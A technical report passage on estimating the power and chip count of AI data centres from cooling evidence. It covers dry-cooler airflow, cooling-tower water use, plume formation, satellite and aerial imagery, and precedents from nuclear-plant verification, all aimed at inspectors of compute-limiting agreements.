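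Zhang and colleagues mapped the same effect worldwide. With water entering the racks at 40 °C, dry coolers alone were enough for at least 99.5% of the year on 71% of the world's land. The share rose to 77% at 45 °C and 100% at 49 °C. These shares are coarse because the model divides the world into 19 climate zones and counts each zone as either passing or failing. When the researchers checked the cities individually, only Abu Dhabi needed water warmer than 49 °C. Evaporative equipment met the same 99.5% standard in every zone with water at 33 °C, which is why operators with colder loops have so often used it.

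NVIDIA says that Rubin servers accept coolant at up to 45 °C and that the coolant leaves the chips at about 55 °C. Ali Heydari, its director of data centre cooling, expects some climates to need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year", or about 88 hours. The company also warns that cooling a building in Phoenix is very different from cooling one in the Scottish Highlands.

Operators may run below the 45 °C limit because hot chips draw more power. Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use with evaporative cooling was lowest at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. They used data from current chips and say it is unclear whether Rubin behaves the same way. Manufacturers also still expect to sell chillers for these systems. Climate Control News' *60MW cooling blueprint* (2026) describes a Daikin Applied design for Rubin racks that combines water-cooled chillers with dry coolers. An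 inspector who finds a chiller therefore cannot rule out the newest chips.

Where liquid cooling makes the chiller unnecessary, it saves a lot of electricity. During six summer days in the Tampa model, the dry-cooler fans drew 9 to 17 kW, while a chiller and cooling tower supplying 12 °C water for the same computers drew 260 to 386 kW.

### One megawatt on a mild day and a hot one

Suppose a dry cooler must remove 1 MW from water that arrives at 55 °C and has to leave at 45 °C. These are NVIDIA's chip temperatures, and using them for the facility loop ignores the degree or two lost in the CDU. Suppose also that the coil is large enough to warm the air to 50 °C. The air then gains 30 °C on a 20 °C day but only 12 °C on a 38 °C day. With the same air density as before, the airflow formula gives:

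20 °C day: 1,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 30) ≈ 28 cubic metres per second

38 °C day: 1,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,005 × 12) ≈ 69 cubic metres per second

Removing the same heat takes two and a half times as much air on the hot day. The airflow needed that day also depends more on the size of the coil. If the air left at 45 °C instead of 50 °C, the figure would rise to only 33 on the mild day but to about 118 on the hot day.

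On the hot day, the site would need 14 fans like those on the 109 kW dry cooler, which each move 5.2 cubic metres per second. On the mild day, the operator could run all 14 at 40% speed. By the fifth-power rule, that would make them about 20 dB quieter, so the noise level at 100 metres would fall from about 47 to 27 dBA, below the night-time background at the rural spots in Illinois.

At a hybrid site where air carries 13% of the heat, a few air conditioners would remove that heat, and the dry cooler would need 13% less airflow.

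### A small building with a large radiator

Liquid cooling lets operators fit the same power into much less floor space. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows for 227 kW per rack and puts 16 racks, holding 1,152 chips, in a 5 MW unit. At that ratio, a 1 MW site needs three or four main racks, plus network, storage and power equipment. With air-cooled racks at 7 to 10 kW each, it would need at least 100. A rack from the previous generation covers about 0.64 square metres, so the main racks of a 1 MW site could take up less than 3 square metres.

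The outdoor equipment does not shrink nearly as much. Fourteen fans of the size used above would still take up about 25 square metres, several times the area of the racks they serve. A large fan array beside a small building with few or no air intakes in its walls would be consistent with liquid cooling. But many factories and cold stores also have a lot of cooling equipment for their size.

Very large sites have the same outdoor fans. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where hot water runs to cooling fins on each side of the building and 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 metres) across, blow air over the fins. The site also has what Microsoft calls the world's second-largest water-cooled chiller plant. The chillers use water to carry heat to the fins, but the water stays in the pipes.

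### What "zero water" covers

Microsoft announced in 2024 that its new data centre design "consumes zero water for cooling". Its *Sustainable by design* (2024) explains that builders fill the loop once during construction, and the same water then circulates between servers and chillers. The claim covers only water evaporated to cool the servers during operation, not the first fill or the water used in restrooms and kitchens. Priest and Solomon use the more careful phrase "zero water for cooling during operations" in *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth*.

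The claim may also apply to only part of a site. At Fairwater, the closed loop serves just over 90% of capacity. The remaining servers are cooled with outdoor air, with water added on the hottest days. Microsoft compares the site's total annual water use to that of a typical restaurant.

The claim also doesn't rule out chillers. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter water consumption fact sheet*, its direct-to-chip sites use either air-cooled chillers or water-cooled chillers with "fin fan units". Microsoft accepts slightly higher electricity use to avoid evaporating water. NVIDIA uses the phrase "zero water consumption" for a different design, in which dry coolers provide nearly all the cooling.

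The two companies' water savings are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Microsoft says its design saves more than 125 million litres a year per data centre, based on its fleet average of 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the saving for 1 MW of IT power would be 2.6 million litres a year. NVIDIA claims a saving of about 2.6 million gallons (9.8 million litres) per megawatt. NVIDIA's baseline is a conventional cooling-tower system, whereas much of Microsoft's fleet already cools with outside air and little water.

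A "closed loop" cooling system is not necessarily a "zero water" one, as Masanet points out. A closed-circuit cooling tower still evaporates the water it sprays over its coil. Zhang and colleagues' model of such towers gives a WUE of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, or 3 to 23 million litres a year for 1 MW. Some dry coolers also have wetted pads for hot weather, and a hall of liquid-cooled racks may still need humidifiers. An inspector should therefore ask whether any equipment on the site evaporates water, and in what weather.

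Filling a cooling loop for the first time takes little water. Masanet cites a rule of thumb for chilled-water loops that works out to roughly 3,000 to 11,000 litres per megawatt of cooling, about what an average American home uses indoors in one to three weeks. WUE doesn't count this first fill. Operators may occasionally flush and refill a loop, and Microsoft says it collects any glycol mixture it removes and has it hauled away.

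## How much water does evaporative cooling use, and when does it make a visible plume?

Sites that cool by evaporating water use more of it as they give off more heat, and in some weather a white plume forms above their cooling towers. A verifier might hope to estimate a site's computing power from its water bill, or to tell from the plume whether the site is running.

### From a megawatt of heat to a water bill

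A kilogram of water absorbs about 2.43 megajoules as it evaporates in a cooling tower. If evaporation carried away all the heat of a 1 MW load, the tower would lose:

1,000,000 watts ÷ 2,430,000 joules per kilogram ≈ 0.41 kilograms per second

That comes to about 35 cubic metres a day. Cooling by warming water instead of evaporating it takes far more. In *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (2000), a study of how satellites could monitor nuclear plants, Hui Zhang notes that warming a kilogram of water by 10 °C absorbs only 2% as much heat as evaporating it. A site that drew river water, warmed it by 10 °C and returned it would need about 2,000 cubic metres a day for the same megawatt, but would consume almost none of it.

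A tower needs more water than it evaporates, because evaporation leaves dissolved salts behind. The operator drains some of the salty water, called blowdown, and replaces all the losses with fresh make-up water. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* gives the balance as make-up = evaporation + blowdown + drift, where drift is the small amount that escapes as droplets. The amount of blowdown depends on the "cycles of concentration", the ratio of salt in the blowdown to salt in the make-up water. If drift is negligible, then:

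blowdown = evaporation ÷ (cycles − 1)

Many towers run at two to four cycles, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, and six or more may be possible. The table shows daily water use in cubic metres for 1 MW of heat.

| Cycles of concentration | Evaporation | Blowdown | Make-up water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 35 | 18 | 53 |
| 4 | 35 | 12 | 47 |
| 6 | 35 | 7 | 42 |

The average American home uses 522 litres a day indoors, according to Masanet, so 47 cubic metres a day would supply about 90 homes. A site rejecting 0.1 MW would use about the same amount of water as nine homes, and one rejecting 10 MW about the same as 900. A water utility would notice a new customer using as much water as 900 homes, but could easily mistake one using as much as nine for a restaurant or a laundry.

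Real towers usually evaporate less than this, because some of the heat leaves as warmer air. In Hui Zhang's example, warming a kilogram of air from 20 to 30 °C absorbs 10 kilojoules, and evaporating enough water to keep that air saturated absorbs another 28, so evaporation carries about three-quarters of the heat. Cold air can hold less vapour, so by the same calculation evaporation carries only about 55% when air warms from 5 to 15 °C. In a hot desert, air can leave the tower cooler than it entered, and evaporation then absorbs heat from the air as well as the whole load.

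### What operators report

At four cycles, removing all the heat by evaporation takes just under 2 litres of make-up water per kilowatt-hour of heat. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, that gives a WUE of about 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Microsoft's first data centres, in the early 2000s, also averaged 2.3, according to Priest and Solomon, but by 2025 the company's average had fallen to 0.27. Figures from different operators may not be comparable because, according to Masanet, some count all the water entering a site while others subtract the water they discharge. Subtracting the discharge would lower the figure for this tower from 2.3 to about 1.8.

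An average also hides large differences between sites. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists electricity and water use for 29 locations in the year to June 2025. Fifteen of them drew less than 10 MW on average. A location can include several buildings, however, and some may have been filling up with servers during the year. The table shows seven of the fifteen. The last column divides water use by all the electricity used, not just IT energy, so it is somewhat lower than the WUE.

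| Location | Average power | Water withdrawn in the year | Litres per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta | 2.5 MW | 84 million litres | 3.8 |
| Querétaro | 0.7 MW | 19 million litres | 3.0 |
| Atlanta | 1.3 MW | 19 million litres | 1.6 |
| Kuala Lumpur | 2.3 MW | 23 million litres | 1.2 |
| Milan | 5.4 MW | 6 million litres | 0.13 |
| Warsaw | 9.4 MW | 2 million litres | 0.02 |
| Auckland | 2.2 MW | Under 1 million litres | Under 0.05 |

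Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland drew nearly the same power, but Jakarta withdrew more than three times as much water as Kuala Lumpur and at least 84 times as much as Auckland. An inspector who knew only the water figures and assumed 47 cubic metres a day per megawatt would estimate Jakarta's power at 4.9 MW, about twice its true figure, and Warsaw's at 0.12 MW, about an eightieth of its true figure.

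Jakarta's figure is higher than evaporative cooling can easily explain. A tower removing all the heat by evaporation would need only about 2.9 litres per kilowatt-hour, even at two cycles of concentration. Microsoft doesn't give a reason, but its figure includes all water brought onto the site, whatever its use.

Some of these water figures may not be independent evidence of electricity use. Microsoft bases most of them on utility bills, but where it has no data it estimates water use from electricity use and the type of cooling. An inspector who checked declared electricity against such an estimate would be comparing the declaration with a number derived from it, and should therefore ask for meter readings.

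### From one monthly figure back to IT power

Suppose a water meter shows that a suspected site with a cooling tower took in 1,400 cubic metres in a 30-day month, or about 47 cubic metres a day. The simple rule gives 1 MW of heat. The table shows how much the IT power could differ from that figure if the tower handles all the site's heat.

| Assumption | Least computing | Middle case | Most computing |
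|---|---|---|---|
| Share of water used for anything but the tower | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Cycles of concentration | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of heat carried by evaporation | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| PUE | 1.64 | 1.3 | 1.09 |
| Heat rejected | 0.53 MW | 1.27 MW | 2.0 MW |
| IT power | 0.33 MW | 0.97 MW | 1.85 MW |

The highest figure in the table is nearly six times the lowest. The likely range is narrower, because a real site is unlikely to be at the extreme of every row at once. But if dry coolers removed half the heat, the upper figure would double to 3.7 MW, and if they removed all of it, the water bill would not depend on the computing at all. Converting megawatts to chips adds more uncertainty. At 500 to 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the table's range corresponds to about 160 to 6,500 H100-equivalents.

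A second meter, on the blowdown line, would help a lot because evaporation is the difference between make-up and blowdown. The inspector would no longer have to guess the cycles or separate out the water used in restrooms. If the two meters showed 35 cubic metres of evaporation a day, and weather records indicated that evaporation carried 70% to 80% of the heat, the tower would be rejecting 1.25 to 1.43 MW. The same range of PUE gives an IT power of about 0.8 to 1.3 MW.

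Many operators have ordinary reasons to keep such records. The U.S. Department of Energy advises installing both meters and logging their readings, and it suggests asking the water utility for a discount on sewer charges for water that evaporates. It also says the ratio of make-up flow to blowdown flow should match the ratio of the blowdown's salt concentration to the make-up's, which a handheld conductivity meter can measure. If the ratios differ, the tower may be leaking, or someone may be drawing off water for another purpose.

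A single month's water use is hard to interpret because it depends on the weather. According to *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), a study of water management at data centres, on-site water use for the same IT load varies with temperature, humidity, tower characteristics and site design. A site with wetted pads may use water only on the hottest days, and a hybrid site may cool without evaporating water all winter. Masanet reproduces a simulation of a data centre in El Paso, Texas, in which WUE varies widely by hour and by month, depending on the cooling system.

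Storage tanks make water use a less reliable sign of computing activity over shorter periods. Some sites store water or chilled water to reduce their peak demand on the utility, so an hourly meter can show when the tank was filling instead of when the computers were busy. Tanks matter much less over a month, because storing a month's make-up water for 1 MW of heat would take 1,400 cubic metres, more than half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

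Water used for other purposes is a bigger problem when computers share a building. Masanet notes that a small server room in an office building may have no separate water supply. Its heat may go to the building's cooling tower, where a 0.1 MW load would add about 5 cubic metres of water use a day at four cycles of concentration, or about 7 at two. The US Department of Energy's Federal Energy Management Program says such towers are common at airports, hospitals, hotels and large offices. Cooling towers account for 28% of water use in commercial buildings on average, according to *Alternative Water Treatment for Cooling Towers* (2025) by GSA, the agency that manages US federal buildings.

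The seasonal pattern of water use is more informative than the total. A tower that cools an office runs little on winter nights, whereas one that cools computers may run all year. Continuous winter use would therefore suggest that the tower cools more than office space, but the heat could come from a factory process or an ordinary data centre. Masanet cites an estimate of around 13,000 midsize corporate data centres in the United States alone, which use about as much water per kilowatt-hour as larger sites.

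Heavy evaporation is good evidence that a site gives off a lot of heat, but low water use is poor evidence that it doesn't. *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that cooling systems that use less water on site may use more electricity. An inspector should therefore read the water and electricity meters together.

### Why the same tower steams on one day and not another

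Water vapour is invisible, but the white plume above a cooling tower consists of droplets, which can form when warm, moist exhaust mixes with cooler air. They form if the mixture's vapour pressure, the part of its pressure that comes from water vapour, exceeds the limit for its temperature, called the saturation pressure. The excess vapour condenses.

Suppose saturated exhaust at 30 °C mixes with an equal amount of outdoor air at 5 °C and 80% relative humidity. The vapour pressures are 4.25 kilopascals (kPa) in the exhaust and 0.70 in the outdoor air. The mixture takes roughly the average of both temperature and vapour pressure:

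temperature: (30 + 5) ÷ 2 = 17.5 °C

vapour pressure: (4.25 + 0.70) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.5 kPa

Saturation pressure at 17.5 °C is only 2.0 kPa, so the excess vapour condenses into fog. On a hot day, saturated exhaust at 32 °C might mix with outdoor air at 30 °C and 40% humidity. The mixture would be at 31 °C with a vapour pressure of 3.2 kPa, well below the saturation pressure of 4.5 kPa, so no fog would form.

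Fog can form because saturation pressure rises faster and faster with temperature. On a graph of vapour pressure against temperature, saturation is an upward-bending curve, while mixtures of exhaust and outdoor air lie on a straight line. Fog forms wherever the line is above the curve. The plume disappears as it mixes with more outdoor air. In the cold-day example, once each part of exhaust has mixed with nineteen parts of outdoor air, the vapour pressure is 0.88 kPa, below the saturation pressure of 0.95 kPa, so the droplets have evaporated.

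In mild weather, whether a plume is visible depends on the humidity. For saturated exhaust at 30 °C and outdoor air at 20 °C, fog forms only when the outdoor relative humidity is above about 78%. A tower with a constant load could therefore produce a visible plume at dawn and none in the afternoon. An inspector who photographed it only in the afternoon might wrongly conclude that the site had shut down.

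### Estimating heat from the size of a plume

*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to measure a cooling tower's heat from the size of its plume. The researchers set up eight cameras around a twelve-cell tower at a gas-fired power plant in the south-eastern United States. Software marked the plume in each picture and combined the views into a three-dimensional shape. A computer model then raised the assumed exhaust temperature until the simulated plume matched the photographed one in size, which gave an estimate of the heat.

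The average of 289 estimates was 343 MW, close to the 378 MW from the plant's own data. But the individual estimates were off by 103 MW on average, more than a quarter of the true load. Plume volumes ranged from 1,274 to 2,247,000 cubic metres, mostly because of the weather. An error of 1 °C in the dewpoint depression (the gap between the air temperature and the temperature at which dew forms) changed the estimated power by 17%.

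Averaging many pictures largely cancelled out the errors, and 50 estimates were enough to bring the average error down to 4.5%. The choice of weather station still mattered: the model's estimates averaged 98% of the true power with data from six urban or military airfields, but only 79% with data from five rural ones. The researchers also knew the size of the tower and how many of its fans were running, both of which an inspector outside the fence might have to estimate.

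A small site's plume would be harder to see. Each of the twelve cells in the power plant's tower is 10 metres across, and they averaged about 32 MW each, more than the entire heat output of a 10 MW site. Based on Hui Zhang's figures for saturated air, a tower rejecting 1 MW needs about 22 cubic metres of air per second. At the power plant's exhaust speed of 6 metres per second, its opening would be about 2.2 metres across. Li and Flynn (2021), in *Cooling tower plume abatement and plume modeling*, cite a formula in which the visible plume's volume grows with the cube of the tower's diameter. By that formula, the 1 MW tower's plume would have about 1% of the volume of the plume from one power plant cell in the same weather.

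Measurement errors are also proportionally larger for small plumes, because blurred edges make up more of their volume. When Sobecki and colleagues widened the plume outlines to correct for missed edges, the smallest plumes grew by the largest percentage. A plume over a small site could show that a tower was running, but would give only a very rough idea of the heat released.

### Towers designed to avoid plumes

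A wet tower can run in cold weather without a visible plume, because some towers are built to prevent plumes. According to Li and Flynn, this is usually because neighbours dislike the look of a plume, and because in cold weather it can reduce visibility or leave ice on nearby roads.

The most common design has a wet section and a dry section side by side. Some air passes through the wet section and becomes saturated, while other air passes over dry coils that warm it without adding moisture. The two streams mix before they leave the tower, so the exhaust is not saturated. If half the exhaust in the cold-day example were outdoor air that dry coils had heated to 30 °C, the exhaust would leave at about 58% humidity and would not form fog at any point as it mixed with the outdoor air.

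Cooling towers with a dry section cost more because of the extra coils, and they evaporate less water when that section is in use. A site using one would then have both a smaller plume and a lower water bill, so the two are not independent signs to an inspector that little is running.

Plume-abatement towers can still produce visible plumes at some times of year. Li and Flynn cite an industry test code under which a typical design allows a visible plume for 15% to 20% of the year, counting day and night. One example in their review is designed for 5 °C and 90% humidity, and colder air could still produce a plume. Repeated observations in cold, damp weather are therefore more useful than one clear picture.

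### What analysts saw at nuclear plants

Nuclear analysts have used plumes and heat for decades to judge whether plants are running. Hui Zhang examined how satellites could help verify a proposed treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. A fuller analysis, *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000), used declassified American spy-satellite photographs to show that commercial satellites with one-metre resolution could detect vapour from large operating cooling towers.

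A September 1971 photograph shows plumes above the towers of two plutonium-production reactors at Tomsk-7 in Russia. The reactors averaged about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat, and the tower tops were about 30 metres across. Plumes from the towers of the gaseous-diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, were visible even in a satellite image with 30-metre resolution. The plant enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. Because of the compressors this required, the plant used about 2,260 MW of electricity at full capacity, and more than 90% of a diffusion plant's electricity becomes heat that its cooling system must remove.

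These heat loads were far larger than those of small compute sites. The table gives approximate heat loads, except for Portsmouth, where the figure is electricity at full capacity.

| Plant | Size | Compared with 1 MW | Compared with 10 MW | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth diffusion plant | 2,260 MW | 2,260 times | 226 times | Plumes and warm roofs |
| Tomsk-7, larger reactor | 1,900 MW | 1,900 times | 190 times | Plumes |
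| Tomsk-7, smaller reactor | 1,200 MW | 1,200 times | 120 times | Plumes |
| Lanzhou diffusion plant, China | 77 MW | 77 times | 8 times | No clear heat signal; may have been off |
| Brookhaven research reactor, New York | 60 MW | 60 times | 6 times | No convincing heat signal while running |

Researchers obtained Landsat-5 satellite thermal images of the Brookhaven reactor for one day when it was running and one when it was off, and they found no convincing sign of its heat in the image from the day it was running. This is the most direct evidence that small sites may be hard to detect this way. However, Landsat-5's thermal pixels were 120 metres wide, so the result is weak evidence about what sharper sensors could detect.

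Even at Portsmouth, thermal images did not clearly reveal a large shutdown in one building. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, searched ten years of Landsat-5 images of the plant, found about five usable ones a year, and analysed two. The roofs of the three process buildings were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the surrounding landscape in the 1991 image and 18 to 22 °C warmer in the 1994 image. By 1994 the operator had shut down about 90% of the enrichment stages in one building, and its roof was 4 °C cooler than a neighbour's. But image processing could account for 2 °C of this difference, and Bernstein did not conclude that he had detected the shutdown. He recommended using thermal images to trigger or supplement inspections, not as a method of verification on their own.

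More efficient uranium enrichment removed much of what satellites could detect. Gas centrifuges enrich the same amount of uranium as a diffusion plant with about a tenth of the energy and a tenth of the roof area. Hui Zhang noted that small centrifuge plants don't need cooling towers and that the thermal satellites of the time could not detect their warm roofs. Newer AI chips similarly do the same computing with less heat and often need no evaporative cooling.

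The closest precedent in size is North Korea's "5 MWe" reactor at Yongbyon. The name refers to its electrical output. Analysts usually put its heat output at 20 to 25 MW, which is 2 to 2.5 times that of a site releasing 10 MW of heat. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security took a plume from the reactor's cooling tower as a sign that it was running again in *New Satellite Photos of 5MWe Reactor and 50MWe Reactor Construction* (2005). North Korea demolished the tower in 2008, but the reactor's cooling can still produce visible signs. The same institute's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) points to hot water leaving the cooling system and steam rising near the turbine building on a snowy day in December 2025.

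At Yongbyon, analysts already knew which building held the reactor, had years of earlier images for comparison, and needed only to know whether it was running. A plume could likewise show whether a known compute site with its own cooling tower was running. Over an unfamiliar commercial building, a plume would show only that something inside needed cooling.

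## How much can be inferred from pictures of cooling equipment?

An analyst can photograph cooling equipment on any clear day, even when the weather produces no visible plume. The equipment's size limits how much heat a site can release through it, and therefore how much computing the site can sustain. Epoch AI uses this limit to estimate the power of large AI data centres. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little direct information about a site's power and finds cooling a useful clue.

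### From fans to megawatts

The analyst first decides what type of machine the image shows, because Epoch AI has one formula for air-cooled chillers and another for cooling towers. The next step is to count the units and their fans, and to measure the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and they turn these features into a cooling capacity for each unit. Two more steps give the site's power:

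IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The cooling equipment has to remove more heat than the servers produce but less than the whole site produces, so the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with the seven two-fan cooling towers at Google's Omaha site, whose total capacity the formula puts at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 US gallons a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute count as one "tower ton", which stands for 4,396 watts of heat:

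144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tower tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. However, the permit lists only water flow, and using the convention to convert that to heat means assuming that the water cools by about 5.6 °C in the tower. If it cooled by 8 °C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The match therefore shows that Epoch AI can work out a tower's nominal rating from a photograph, but not how much heat the tower releases on a given day.

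At Omaha, dividing the 210.5 MW capacity of one building's towers by an overhead of 1 to 1.2 gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI lists only 79 MW for each building. Its entry doesn't explain the gap. The towers may include spares, or Google may have sized them for humid summer days or for more servers than it has installed. An analyst who treated the towers' capacity as the building's load would overestimate its IT power by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7.

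### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on these reference data after finding larger errors, so the model would probably be less accurate at a new site. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is a better guide to its accuracy there. If it put a site at 10 MW, the true figure would be between about 7 and 14 MW four times out of five. Judging by product specifications, errors could reach a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

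Sites with several kinds of equipment can be harder to assess from pictures. Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by xAI, has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. The study's author had helped Epoch AI annotate its images, so this is not an independent test of the method.

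Mistaking one type of machine for another causes much larger errors. Epoch AI's impossibly high estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site came from applying the tower formula to dry, air-cooled condensers. Removing a megawatt of heat takes about 83 cubic metres of air per second in a dry machine but about 22 in a tower, so the same airflow removes nearly four times as much heat in a tower.

The mistake was obvious at Fairwater, but a fourfold overestimate at a 2 MW site would give 8 MW, which is believable for a small industrial building.

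The method doesn't work where the fans are out of sight, as at Amazon's standard buildings, so Epoch AI has to rely on other evidence there, such as permits and company statements.

For the best-known sites, Epoch AI can compare many kinds of evidence. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It can also often infer the type of chip from the owner and the opening date. For example, it would assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 has a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. An inspector looking at an undeclared site may not know the owner or the opening date, and would then have to allow for the full range of 500 to 3,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

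### What a small site looks like from above

Satellite images are often too coarse to show the fans on a small site's cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists study finds that analysts can identify most features of a large data centre at a resolution of 50 centimetres, where each pixel covers a square 50 centimetres wide. The fans on air-cooled chillers generally become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. Aerial photographs can be much sharper. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a composite of satellite and aerial images with a resolution of 3 centimetres.

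The table shows how many pixels would span various objects. The 10-metre column corresponds to Sentinel-2, a European satellite programme whose images are free.

| Object | Size | 10 m | 50 cm | 30 cm | 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square building of 2,000 m² | 45 m | 4–5 | 89 | 149 | 1,490 |
| Air-cooled chiller, lengthwise | 9.5 m | 1 | 19 | 32 | 317 |
| Fan of an Omaha cooling tower | 5.5 m | Under 1 | 11 | 18 | 183 |
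| Opening of a 1 MW cooling tower | 2.2 m | Under 1 | 4 | 7 | 73 |
| Fan of a chiller or dry cooler | 0.9 m | Under 1 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a chiller fan is a dark blob three pixels wide. An analyst may be able to count the fans in a row in good light, but can't measure their diameter well enough to tell a large fan from a slightly smaller one.

Even a sharper image may not show what type of cooling unit is present, its capacity or whether it is a spare. Suppose an aerial photograph shows two identical boxes beside a small building, each 9.5 by 2.3 metres with rows of fans on top. Mitsubishi Electric sells chillers of 1,207 and 1,768 kW in a frame of that size. The boxes could also be dry coolers, which look much the same from above but would reject only about 700 kW each at that size. One of the boxes might be a spare. The table applies a cooling overhead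 of 1.2 to each possibility.

| What the two boxes are | Cooling needed at full load | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chillers, no spare | 3.5 MW | 2.9 MW |
| Smaller chillers, no spare | 2.4 MW | 2.0 MW |
| Dry coolers, no spare | 1.5 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Smaller chillers, one spare | 1.2 MW | 1.0 MW |
| Dry coolers, one spare | 0.7 MW | 0.6 MW |

The highest IT power is about five times the lowest. After conversion to chips, the range becomes roughly 300 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

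A closer look would narrow the range considerably. An observer could see from the street or a drone whether the machines have compressors. Anyone who could read the model number on the nameplate could look up the capacity instead of estimating it. If these were the smaller chillers, the IT power would be either 1 or 2 MW, depending on whether one was a spare.

A small site is also harder to recognise as a data centre. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A 1 MW site might have only one generator and an ordinary transformer, much like a large supermarket or a clinic.

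### Does a cooling tower mark out a 10 MW site?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can still find most sites of about 10 MW by their cooling equipment, but that smaller sites blend in with ordinary buildings. The table gives the equipment they expect at each size and the US survey figures they cite.

| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Cooling equipment expected | US commercial buildings with similar equipment |
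|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 MW) | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, 19% of floor space |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | Two to six small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged units: 43% of buildings, 58% of floor space |

Large offices and hospitals often have cooling towers, but Koopmanschap and Barten call a group of towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres anomalous. A tower on a building that small would help an inspector narrow a search, but would still leave many candidates. About 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have cooling towers, so 100,000 of them would include about 3,000 with towers. If ten of the 100,000 were undeclared AI sites, and all ten had towers, only one in 300 of the buildings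 with towers would be an undeclared site. The share may be well below 3% for buildings near 2,000 square metres, since the survey category behind the 3% includes buildings nine times that size, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no separate figure.

They also describe chillers as unremarkable, although central chillers are about as rare. In the survey, buildings with central chillers are on average about six times as large as a typical commercial building, so a chiller on a very small building would be unusual too.

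The amount of cooling per square metre of floor is a better test than the type of machine. An office needs very roughly 100 watts of cooling per square metre. A 10 MW site that releases 12 MW of heat from 2,000 square metres needs 6,000 watts per square metre, 60 times as much as an office. A 1 MW site in a building of 200 square metres would need about the same amount per square metre as the larger site, whether it used a tower, a chiller or a dry cooler.

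Factories and cold stores would still cause false alarms, and the test works only if the computers have a building to themselves. A 0.1 MW server room in an office of 10,000 square metres would add only about a tenth to the office's own cooling load, which would not show in a photograph.

Many 10 MW sites won't have a cooling tower, because dry coolers are enough in most climates if the servers can be cooled with warm water. Koopmanschap and Barten expect sites of this size to have tall arrays on the ground, unlike the smaller towers on some commercial roofs, but a site that evaporates water could use just one large fan cell or a few small ones.

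Newer chips weaken the argument further. With Nvidia's newest chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only 2.8 MW, which by Koopmanschap and Barten's account is too little for a cooling tower to be economical. A 10 MW site with these chips would hold about 35,000 H100-equivalents. If satellites reliably find only sites above 10 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, they could miss sites with more than three times the computing capacity the paper describes as mostly detectable.

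### Finding a tower and finding out what it cools

Public-health investigators already look for small cooling towers in aerial images, because people can catch Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, by breathing in droplets from a contaminated tower. *Large Community Outbreak of Legionnaires Disease Potentially Associated with a Cooling Tower* describes a 2022 investigation in Napa County, California. The investigators identified seven facilities with possible sources of infection within a 1.6-kilometre radius of the cluster of patients' homes. Together, the facilities had seven cooling towers, a decorative fountain and a machine that sprays mist on vegetables.

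Besides using aerial images, the investigators inspected sites in person and telephoned businesses and tower maintenance companies to confirm where the towers were and what they were used for. A treaty inspector would have the same problem telling a tower's use from aerial images, because its top looks the same whether the water comes from a hotel's air conditioning or from racks of chips.

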